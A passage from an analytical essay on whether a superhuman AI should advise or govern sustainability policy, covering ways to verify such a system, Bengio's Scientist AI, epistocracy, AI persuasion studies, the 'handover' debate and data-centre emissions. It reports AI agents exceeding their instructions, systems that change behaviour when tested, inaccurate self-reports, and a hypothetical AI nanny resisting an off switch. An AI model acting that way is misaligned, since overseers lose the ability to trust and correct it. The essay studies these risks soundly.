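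A planner would face the same trade-off for fifty years. People would want it to persist despite obstacles, but some of those obstacles would be people who stood in its way. For an adviser, inaccurate reporting is the greater worry. If it claims to have examined soil surveys from 400 farms but examined only 40, the ministry will trust its conclusions far more than it should.

These cases show that systems can exceed their instructions, and that a more capable model can be less obedient. They are weaker evidence about a future guide. The July agents had been assigned to hack, so when they broke into a website they were doing their job badly, not taking on a different task. The reports don't show that any of these systems had lasting power as a goal. Mint also mentions tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was more likely than two earlier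 models to carry out unauthorised attacks, but those attacks were simulated. Developers may train a future guide quite differently.

OpenAI found the faults by testing and withheld the model, which partly supports Pinker and Garfinkel. But testers can only find faults they recognise. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some systems can already detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A clean test result would therefore be less reassuring from a superhuman system than from a weaker one.

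### How a novice can judge an expert

People have always had to rely on experts who know more than they do. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. He proposed five things to consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, how those who assess expertise rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are harder to use when the expert is a machine with no equals.

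Laypeople often can't follow an expert's reasoning, but they may notice who answers objections well, and Goldman gave this some weight as evidence of expertise. A superhuman AI could probably win a debate from either side, so winning would be little evidence that it was right. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio warns that AI agents may learn to persuade people to act in ways that suit the AI.

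Credentials depend on examiners who can recognise a right answer. Hydrologists could test the system on what they already know, but not on what it alone has discovered. Its guidance could also be biased. Its owner may hold shares in a fertiliser company, and the system may have acquired aims in training that a declaration of interests would not reveal.

Agreement among experts counts for less when they aren't independent. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. The principle seems to apply to exact copies of an AI. Agreement from another company's AI might add something, because that system could have disagreed, but it has probably learned from much of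 the same text.

Suppose several rival systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer that three of them agree on has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. But if half of each system's mistakes come from a shared flaw that makes all of them wrong at once, agreement among three raises the chance only from 90 to about 94 percent. If a hundred such systems all agreed, they would probably be wrong. When the shared flaw isn't affecting their answers, about five of the hundred should still make mistakes of their own, so a unanimous answer suggests that the flaw has made them all wrong.

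Track records are the most promising test. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which few people can calculate but anyone can see when it arrives. After *n* successes and no failures, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. People would therefore need about 300 successes in a row to show that fewer than 1 percent of a system's plans fail. The system could make 300 forecasts of river levels in a month or two, but if it started 300 fifty-year plans today, nobody would have the results before 2076.

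### A proof and a peat bog

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties because a small program can check it, even if finding it took genius. A sound checker rejects a false proof however clever or dishonest its author is. People have to make sure that the checker has no bugs and that the theorem is the one they wanted. Mathematics is still one of the safest places to use a superhuman system, but success there is little evidence of its reliability elsewhere.

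*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer takes very little effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Land-use plans are even harder to test, because a country has only one set of peatlands, while a drug company can recruit thousands of patients. By 2076 the country will also have had fifty years of unusual weather, changing food prices and new governments, so people may not agree on whether the plan caused the result. The officials who decided whether to approve it will have retired, and if they were wrong to reject it, much of the peat will be gone.

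Peat can disappear within a few lifetimes. When farmers drain it, air gets in and the peat rots, shrinks and releases carbon dioxide. At Holme Fen in eastern England, an iron post whose top was level with the ground in 1851 now sticks out by about four metres.

### Checking the plan in parts

The ministry could start by having the system list its assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the drained fields emit greenhouse gases equal to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide a hectare each year, and that the marsh would emit 5, mostly as methane. The marsh would then emit 25 tonnes less per hectare each year, or 125 million tonnes less from 100,000 hectares over fifty years. Changing the assumptions one after another has a large effect on that total.

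| Assumptions | Saving over fifty years (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| As stated | 125 |
| The peat is only half a metre deep | 75 |
| Also, farmers abroad clear an equal area of forest to replace the lost crops | 25 |
| Also, the marsh gives off 15 tonnes a hectare, not 5 | −25 |

The depth matters because peat that sinks 1.5 centimetres a year would lose half a metre in about 33 years. After that, the drained fields would have little carbon left to release, while the marsh would still give off methane. The third row assumes that clearing a hectare of forest releases 500 tonnes.

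Anyone can measure the depth of the peat by pushing a rod into the ground until it stops. The depth will be the same whether the system is honest, mistaken or scheming, so people can check its statement without having to judge its motives. Measuring the marsh's methane takes instruments and a few years. The effect on foreign forests is much harder to check because it depends on the world's food markets. The ministry would at least know which of the system's claims it was accepting on trust.

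People could next check the system's short-term predictions. It might publish twenty for the plan's first two years, covering water levels, emissions, birds and the number of farmers who accept payment, and give each a 90 percent chance of coming true. About eighteen should come true. If only twelve did, either the system was overconfident or something very unlikely had happened. If the predictions were independent and the 90 percent figure was right, the chance of twelve or fewer coming true would be roughly 1 in 2,400. They wouldn't be quite independent, since one dry summer could make several of them wrong.

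Early success can mislead people about later decades. Farmers in Western Australia replaced deep-rooted native plants with wheat and had good harvests for years, but the groundwater slowly rose and brought up salt that eventually ruined large areas. A system with the wrong aim might also choose a plan because it would look good while people were watching. The ministry should therefore ask for early signs of slow damage, such as salt in deep wells, as well as early signs of success.

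Trials in a few regions would show whether the plan itself causes any fall in emissions. The ministry could take eight similar districts and draw lots to pick four for flooding, so that neither officials nor the system could choose the easy ones. If yearly emissions vary between districts by about 10 tonnes a hectare, the typical error in comparing two groups of four is 10 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 7 tonnes. The trial could clearly detect a saving of 25 tonnes, but couldn't reliably distinguish it from a saving of 15. It would also provide little evidence about food prices, because four districts grow too little wheat to affect them.

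Finally, the ministry could ask a rival system to attack the plan. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If one system expects the marsh to give off 5 tonnes and the other expects 15, people would know to measure its emissions, and the judge wouldn't have to decide who argued better. Agreement would be less informative, because the systems may share a flaw and because, as Bengio notes, agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate.

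If the ministry reviewed the results every five years, it would make ten smaller decisions instead of one very large one. Restoring a peat marsh is fairly easy to reverse because people can drain it again, although the farmers may have sold their tractors by then. Releasing a new organism or dimming the sunlight would be much harder to reverse.

### An AI that only predicts

These checks are designed for a system that might cheat. Bengio would rather build one that has nothing to gain by cheating. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could help with research, act as a guardrail on other AI systems and help people build more capable AI safely.

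Bengio and colleagues set out how the system should work in their 2026 safety case. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given data that keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true". If ten newspapers repeat a company's claim that its fertiliser never reaches rivers, the system learns that ten newspapers printed the claim. It still has to estimate whether the fertiliser reaches rivers, by looking for the explanation that best fits all the evidence.

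The Scientist AI's training also never rewards it for what happens after people hear its predictions, so pleasing or frightening them would earn it no reward. An ordinary system rewarded for pleasing ministers would learn to please them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, which people can audit, would carry out any actions and withhold answers that seemed too risky.

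The central mathematical result is that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. If a disaster required twenty particular mistakes, and each independently had a one in ten chance of happening by accident, the chance of all twenty would be one in 10²⁰.

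The last calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a hidden aim would link them. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a predictor with a hidden aim would need a rare pattern of errors, and that nothing in the training would favour that pattern. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure *C* or *R*. The design also requires a method for sorting claims from facts, which they haven't finished. They acknowledge that the system might have knowledge it can't put into words, which people couldn't inspect.

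Even if the argument succeeds, it deals mainly with hidden aims. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents built on top of the predictor, such as a planner. The design could make good advice easier to recognise, though, because the system can list the statements behind a forecast. A prediction about the marsh might come with the statement "the peat is two metres deep" and a probability, and someone could check the depth with a rod.

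Most of the progress since 2025 has been in theory, money and staff. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 employees by July 2026. It hadn't decided what its final product would be, but its immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test core parts of the system.

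LawZero (2026) said in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody outside LawZero can judge whether a Scientist AI predicts as well as the systems it is meant to restrain.

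A predictor without aims can still change what it predicts. A forecast that the marsh plan would succeed might lead farmers to join and make it succeed, while a forecast of failure might keep them away and make it fail. Either forecast could therefore turn out to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice between such forecasts to the separate code, using criteria that people have written and can audit. But whoever wrote those criteria would be helping to decide whether the marsh plan succeeded.

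## Should an AI system advise or govern?

Suppose the marsh plan passes every test. The peat is as deep as the system said, its predictions come true as often as they should, and nobody finds a hidden aim. Some farmers still refuse to flood their fields. An AI adviser would have to leave the decision to the ministry, whose minister voters can eventually replace, but an AI ruler could flood the fields anyway. The authority premise requires a system's power to be both legitimate and safe. The system's accuracy about peat is some evidence that it is safe, but may not make its power any more legitimate.

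### From knowing best to being in charge

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Plato was an early supporter, and compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them can navigate. Rule by algorithm is "algocracy", a word the philosopher John Danaher uses for arrangements in which computer programs limit people's ability to take part in public decisions or understand them. Rule by a superhuman AI would be both an algocracy and an epistocracy, with the AI as the only ruler.

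*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for epistocracy in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows those answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. Therefore the elite should rule.

People who dislike the conclusion often reject the first premise, saying that politics is a matter of taste, or the second, saying that no elite has a monopoly on political knowledge. The objection about knowledge works fairly well against a committee of professors but much less well against a reliable superintelligence, so the machine version of the argument is harder to answer than Plato's. The objection about taste may apply to questions such as how many whales to keep, but not to factual ones such as whether flooding a field will cut its emissions.

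The American philosopher David Estlund rejects the third premise instead. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that this gives them any right to be obeyed. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to take food out of his fridge. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

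Knowledge would justify power only if some further principle connected them. Estlund's test is that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, though not to everyone. In a Cato Unbound debate (2006), he applied this test to the economist Bryan Caplan's view that economists should have more political power. Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, so not all citizens can be expected to accept economists' rule on that ground. These citizens could also doubt an AI system's values, even if its forecasts were perfect.

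In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argued that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since a majority also forces people to do things. Estlund admitted this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and accepted that some bosses are legitimate. He thinks the advantage of equal votes is that nobody has to agree that someone else is wiser.

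The philosopher Jason Brennan reverses Estlund's question. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* recounts his argument that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He needs to show only that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others, not that experts deserve it. But disqualifying a voter doesn't entitle a machine to that person's vote. And if competence meant knowing as much as the best available mind, no human would qualify once a superintelligence existed.

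In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because people may be unable to follow the reasoning behind them. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed that the machine knew best. A farmer who loses her field can ask the minister why, dispute the answer and take it to court. If the decision rests on a calculation over millions of farms that no person can follow, she can still appeal, but neither she nor the judge can dispute the reasoning. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, for example by enhancing people's own abilities, but doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value.

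*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity is wrong when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of a government's duties to them, but not in itself, and that a machine may not be the kind of thing that has such duties. The claim about opacity seems right, because most people can't follow the calculations behind a bridge and are content to drive over it. But if a machine can't owe the farmer an explanation, that seems a good reason to leave the decision to somebody who can.

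### People and animals without a vote

Estlund's question of what makes someone boss is hard to answer for democracy too. About 130 million people are born each year, so by around 2090 the people born from now on will outnumber everyone alive today. None of them can vote on whether the peat survives, and neither can the birds that nest on it. If someone born in 2080 asked what gave today's voters the right to decide, it would be false to answer that they were the majority.

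Elected governments seem to neglect the future, in part because voters let them. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A ruler that never faced an election could spend money on preparation even if voters wouldn't reward it.

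This is the best argument for giving a machine some authority, and Estlund's objection doesn't refute it. But it only supports letting the machine represent future people, which takes much less power than governing present ones. A child's legal guardian can go to court for the child but doesn't gain authority over the rest of the town. Freedom from elections doesn't guarantee foresight either. Soviet planners didn't have to answer to voters, and they drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton.

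Several countries have tried human guardians for future generations. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for the same purpose, then demoted the office to a deputy's post in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can advise and review public bodies but can't overrule them. A guardian that no government could ignore or abolish would be a ruler, at least over whatever it guarded, though supporters of a stronger guardian could fairly say that governments ignore or abolish weak ones.

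Courts offer an option between advising and governing. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, when the cuts would restrict younger people's freedom. Parliament then tightened the targets. A superhuman system could provide very useful evidence in such a case by showing the judges how a law would affect people in 2080. The judges would still give the reasons for their ruling, and parliament would still write the new law.

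### The AI nanny

Goertzel's "AI nanny", the temporary guardian of humanity, would have much more power than a witness. In a 2012 article he argued that the idea deserved serious study, though he didn't claim to be sure of it. The nanny would have to meet several conditions:

- It would be cleverer than people, but not overwhelmingly so, and would be strongly inhibited from raising its own intelligence quickly.
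- It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots.
- Its fixed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and stopping any technology that threatened its work.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals.
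- Within 200 years it would give up control to a more intelligent AI.

An AI nanny is attractive for sustainability because it could prevent irreversible losses, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Goertzel also recognized that it would need limits and an end date.

The limits on the AI nanny are weaker than they look. The nanny would judge what a majority would oppose "if they knew", and when its rule ended it would hand power to another machine instead of back to people. Its inhibition against changing its goals would also inhibit it from correcting any mistake in them. It might even have a duty to stop anyone from building an off switch, since that is arguably a technology that threatens its work.

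Being able to remove a ruler matters even when the ruler is very reliable. Suppose one in ten four-year terms of elected government goes badly wrong, and voters then remove the government. Over 200 years, there would be about five bad terms, or 20 bad years. Now suppose an AI nanny has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong each year, making it about 25 times as reliable, but nobody can remove it. Its chance of going wrong within 200 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, and the expected number of bad years is about 19. That is almost as many as under the elected governments, despite the nanny's greater reliability. If the nanny did fail, the failure would last for about a century of the 200 years on average.

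Goertzel could reply that governments can make permanent mistakes too. If they had a 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a war that ended civilisation, they would face the same 18 percent risk in addition to their 20 bad years. A nanny that prevented such a war would be the better choice. The case for a nanny therefore depends on comparing two small risks of permanent disaster, and nobody knows how to measure either.

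Some people would refuse an AI nanny even if it worked. In an essay for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China the only superpower, so far ahead that they could neither catch up with it nor understand it. In return they would get riches, new medicines and cheap energy, but they could never take back control. He then puts AI in China's place. An American who wouldn't press the button for China needs a reason to press it for an AI. One possible reason is that an AI, unlike China, could be built to serve Americans, but control would be just as hard to recover.

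### Where advice turns into rule

Governments have already given AI systems official roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would free government contracts from corruption. Diella had started out helping people use a government website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating it, so legally it was more a tool of the prime minister than a minister. That December, a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged contracts.

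The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has used AI for advice informally. He told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

Whether an AI system advises or governs depends less on its title than on whether people can refuse its advice and what happens when they do. An adviser that ministers always obey has more power than a minister that does what Rama tells it. If the ministry can reject the marsh plan and choose another, the system is advising. If the 40,000-page plan takes effect unless somebody objects within a week, the system is close to governing. It could also come close to governing by talking people out of objecting.

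*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

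| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

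The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more, faster. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were also very bad at noticing false claims.

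Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 voters favour the marsh plan, 700 oppose it, and no supporter changes sides. At those rates, support would rise to 636 if an AI talked to every opponent, which is a comfortable majority, and to between 468 and 538 if human campaigners did, which might not be enough to win.

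When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is little reassurance, because the fields would already be under water by then. The volunteers were also paid to sit through a long conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do, and people may be harder to persuade on questions that affect their own land.

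A reliable system would presumably tell the truth, but if it could win majority support whenever it wanted, that support would be poor evidence of consent. The study suggests that a ministry could easily take a precaution by limiting its AI adviser to short, slow answers and having it argue against its own plan at equal length. A superhuman persuader might get around these limits, since it would be far better than the AI in these experiments at persuading people in 50 words.

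### Losing control by deferring

People could also give up control without anyone persuading them to. Suppose an official answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, an AI system answers them correctly 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 25 times as often as she is (0.99 × 0.2 against 0.01 × 0.8), so it would be sensible for her to defer every time. But if she always defers, the ministry would get the same decisions without her and could eventually cut her position to save money.

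An official who relies on an AI planner may eventually lose the ability to disagree with it usefully. A 2025 study looked at experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in about 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before the clinics adopted it. Other changes over the same months may explain the drop, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused it. But a ministry that lost its skills this way could still have the legal right to overrule its AI planner long after its staff had forgotten how to run the power grid themselves.

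*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this reasoning to whole societies. According to the onepercentrule blog post *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, the paper's central claim is that institutions have served people's interests only because they needed people to function. The post's own example is an American power company where AI cut an audit from fourteen days to an hour. A person still handles half the work, though that may soon change.

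In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, extends the point to force and taxes. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes. If machines can fight and data centres can supply the revenue, a government might no longer need to bargain with its people at all. This affects the planner's role in particular, because people are supposed to be able to take back its authority. A constitution may say they can, but soldiers who refuse unlawful orders have often mattered more than the text.

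The argument is stronger as a warning than as a prediction. People have long depended on machines they can't replace, such as a city's waterworks, without being governed by them. But a planner would come much closer than a waterworks to deciding what a city should want. The ministry could keep some control by paying officials to make a sample of decisions unaided and by running the grid without the planner for a few days each year. Both would cost money and produce slightly worse decisions, so a government under pressure would be tempted to stop.

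### What the public would accept

In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of the British and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The question combined having fewer politicians with using more AI, so it is hard to know which change people wanted.

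In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI, or by politicians working with an AI. Participants saw decisions by politicians alone as the most democratic. They rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with an AI, but tended to consider decisions by an AI alone illegitimate.

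Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a lot since. They also measure what people would tolerate, which is only part of legitimacy. If 51 percent voted to give an AI system permanent power, the other 49 percent, and everyone born later, could still question its right to govern them.

### The dispute over "handover"

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies began to argue publicly about whether AI should advise or govern. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. She relied mostly on unnamed sources, but also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

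She describes the argument that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show the cars are safer. This is a good argument for letting the car drive, but the passenger still chooses the destination, and driving better gives the car no special claim to make that choice.

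Some of Amodei's past remarks fit Mills's account. He said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

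Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". His argument is close to Estlund's objection. He had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he distinguished from governing. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

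In a follow-up reprinted in Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios reports that people familiar with discussions at the company still describe the belief as common. Both accounts could be true, because employees don't always agree with their chief executive or with one another. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed a handover.

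Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted a future in which everyone has more agency, and thought this would require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang didn't say what the alternative was or offer to slow Meta down.

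Altman took a similar position to Wang's. "I want people to have the agency over the future," he said. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly oppose even a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman said that preventing one means taking into account competitive pressure and accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones. His answer recognises that a handover could happen without anyone wanting it.

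In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, Ball argues that if human managers only slow a company down, competition could push its owners to hand control to AI. He thinks many people in the industry quietly expect this, and he wants people to keep control of what he calls a human conversation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that his remedies, which include restricting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few, could leave a handful of companies in control, which would preserve human rule but do little for most people.

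Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial but thinks none of the companies has a workable way to build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that would avoid a handover and be less bad than one. His criticism applies about equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, since all three say that people should remain in control and none has shown how they would.

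None of the executives in this dispute publicly defended rule by an AI. They differ more over how far an AI planner could go, and Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to apply to planning. Balancing a power grid is a task, but deciding which towns lose power in a shortage is government. Setting a cod quota is both, because the system does a job for the ministry and its decision can keep skippers in port.

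## Is building it worth the emissions, the delay and the risk?

The case for building a superhuman AI to guide sustainability assumes that its benefits would exceed the emissions, delay and risks of building and running it. The system would need electricity, which may come from coal. Emissions are the easiest of the three to measure, and so far they are fairly small.

### What data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. In April 2026 the agency expected them to use 950 by 2030. By November it had raised its forecast to 1,000, which would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

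IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that data centres' electricity demand grew by 17 percent that year, while global demand grew by 3 percent. Because data centres started from a small base, they added only about 70 terawatt-hours, roughly a twelfth of the world's increase. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main sources of growth.

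Much of this electricity is not used for AI, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments. The IEA expects data centres built for AI to triple their use by 2030, and Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) gives the increase as 350 terawatt-hours a year. Since tripling adds twice the current use, these centres must use about 175 terawatt-hours a year now, a little over a third of the total. This is a rough figure for AI, because AI also runs in ordinary data centres.

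The IEA's *Electricity 2025* report put the world's average emissions from electricity at about 445 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Multiplying electricity use by that average gives these totals.

| 2025 | All data centres | Data centres built for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 485 | About 175 |
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 216 | 78 |
| Share of the world's 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases | 0.37 percent | 0.13 percent |

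The IEA's own estimate is lower, presumably because many data centres use cleaner grids than average. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million now. In its November outlook, it expects them to rise faster, by 70 percent by 2030. Rediff reports that coal will then supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres, and gas about 60 percent for America's. Even so, all the world's data centres would emit only a little over half a percent of what the world emits now.

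These figures leave out the emissions from making chips, steel and concrete, which companies include in their own accounts. Kondratenko and colleagues report that Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 29 percent above their 2020 level, and Google's 48 percent above their 2019 level, largely because of data centres. They also point out that optimistic estimates usually count a model's final training run and ignore most of the earlier work. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University measured the whole development of their own family of models and found that it emitted as much carbon as powering an American household for about 100 years. It used as much water as one person uses in about 25 years.

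The energy AI needs to answer a question has fallen quickly. Kondratenko and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a ChatGPT query takes ten times as much energy as a Google search. The IEA now calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. A superhuman system that spent a month designing a climate treaty would probably use energy more like an agent than a simple query.

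Data centres' water use is also small on a world scale. In 2025 the IEA estimated that they used about 560 billion litres a year, mostly to produce their energy, and that this could rise to 1,200 billion by 2030. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, around 7,000 times as much. But a data centre in a dry valley may still compete with local farmers for water.

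Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030, compared with the 62 million tonnes the world threw away in 2022 alone. Demand for a few scarce materials is a greater concern. The IEA estimated in 2025 that by 2030 data centres could need about a tenth of the present supply of gallium, a metal used in power electronics that comes almost entirely from China.

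The larger environmental harm may come from data centres competing with clean energy projects for money and equipment. Asianet Newsable puts investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025. According to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), the IEA's path to net-zero emissions requires about $800 billion a year for electrification by 2035, nearly three times the recent average. Investment in data centres is therefore about twice recent annual spending on electrification. Few of these investors would otherwise have funded heat pumps, but both kinds of project need scarce transformers and grid connections. If a wind farm has to wait two years because a data centre got the transformer first, the data centre's reported emissions won't include the coal burned in the meantime.

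The spending also benefits clean energy in some ways. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, and one operator has signed an agreement for a battery that stores four times as much energy as the previous record.

### Schmidt's bet

In 2024 an interviewer at a conference asked Eric Schmidt whether AI's demand for energy was compatible with climate goals. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* quotes his reply that the world will miss its goals because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports his view that AI's "enormous needs" will outweigh any savings from efficiency.

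Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, a hostile account, describes Schmidt as offering a choice between missing climate targets without AI and emitting even more but having an "alien intelligence" to help. There are other possibilities, such as building AI more slowly and running it on clean power.

Schmidt is probably right that the world will miss its safest target, since UNEP no longer expects to avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C. But further emissions would still do harm. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, and if damage rises faster than temperature, as most economists assume, an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world. His argument also relies on weak sustainability, because it uses up natural capital now in the hope of making something more valuable, and even a superhuman AI might not be able to restore a collapsed ice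 sheet.

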